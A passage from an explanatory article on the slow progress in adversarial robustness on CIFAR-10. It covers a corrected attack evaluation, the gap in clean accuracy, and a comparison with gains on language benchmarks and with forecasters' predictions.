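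The first version of this evaluation contained an error. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the perturbation budget from the result of the previous round, so changes could reach 160/255 instead of 8/255. The figures above come from the corrected version of February 2025. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger models behind the claims of 72% and 78%, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them. Those claims rest on AutoAttack alone, and after the drop from 61.8% to 11.3% they are poor evidence of a new record.

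Fort also argued that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures of the defence. He showed a lecture audience two altered images and a short list of possible labels. Most people chose the same labels as the model, "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea. Two images are weak evidence, but Bartoldson and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

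Clean accuracy rose along with the robustness record, from 92.23% for the 2021 leader to 93.25% in 2023 and 93.68% in 2024. It is still below the 99.50% that the best conventionally trained classifier reaches, according to *VanillaBench*. The record model therefore makes more than twelve times as many errors on unaltered images.

The 98 robust models in the comparison average 12.01 points below that best classifier, and the ten most robust average 5.85 points below it. Some of this gap reflects older or smaller designs, since the average gap is 7.59 points against conventional networks of the same or a similar design. The smallest gap to the best classifier, 4.27 points, is for a model that combines a robust network with an ordinary one, but its robust accuracy is only 68.06%. For most uses, a developer who isn't worried about deliberate attacks has little reason to accept these losses, which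 may help explain why so few people work on the record.

### The language benchmarks and other forecasters

Language models improved much faster. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6% and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, each about 19 points higher than a year earlier. The year's progress eliminated 39% of the remaining errors on MATH and 58% on MMLU, but only 12% on adversarial CIFAR-10. If the highest achievable accuracy on adversarial CIFAR-10 is 90.46%, the year's progress closed 17% of the gap to that maximum.

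Both language records came from OpenAI's GPT-4, a general-purpose model. It set the MMLU record without fine-tuning for the test, and a fine-tuned version set the MATH record. CIFAR-10 robustness did not benefit from a general-purpose model in this way. The nearest equivalent was the general improvement in diffusion models, which Wang and colleagues used to gain four points.

Steinhardt also ranked the forecasters. He put himself and Metaculus, another public forecasting platform, roughly level at the top, followed by the AI experts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, then its superforecasters, then Hypermind. Hypermind's MATH forecast was reasonable, but the MMLU result fell far outside its range, even though its forecasts closed a month after Steinhardt published his. In 2022 he had believed that experts would do worse than the crowd, but after this comparison he became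 more optimistic about them. The comparison is rough because the tournament asked about 2024 and 2030 rather than 2023. It also covers only two language benchmarks, so it is weak evidence of who would have predicted robustness best.

The tournament's organisers reached a similar conclusion about AI progress in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Across MATH, MMLU, a reading test and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But over all 38 questions settled by then, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change. That rule would have been exactly right about adversarial CIFAR-10 in the contest's first year.
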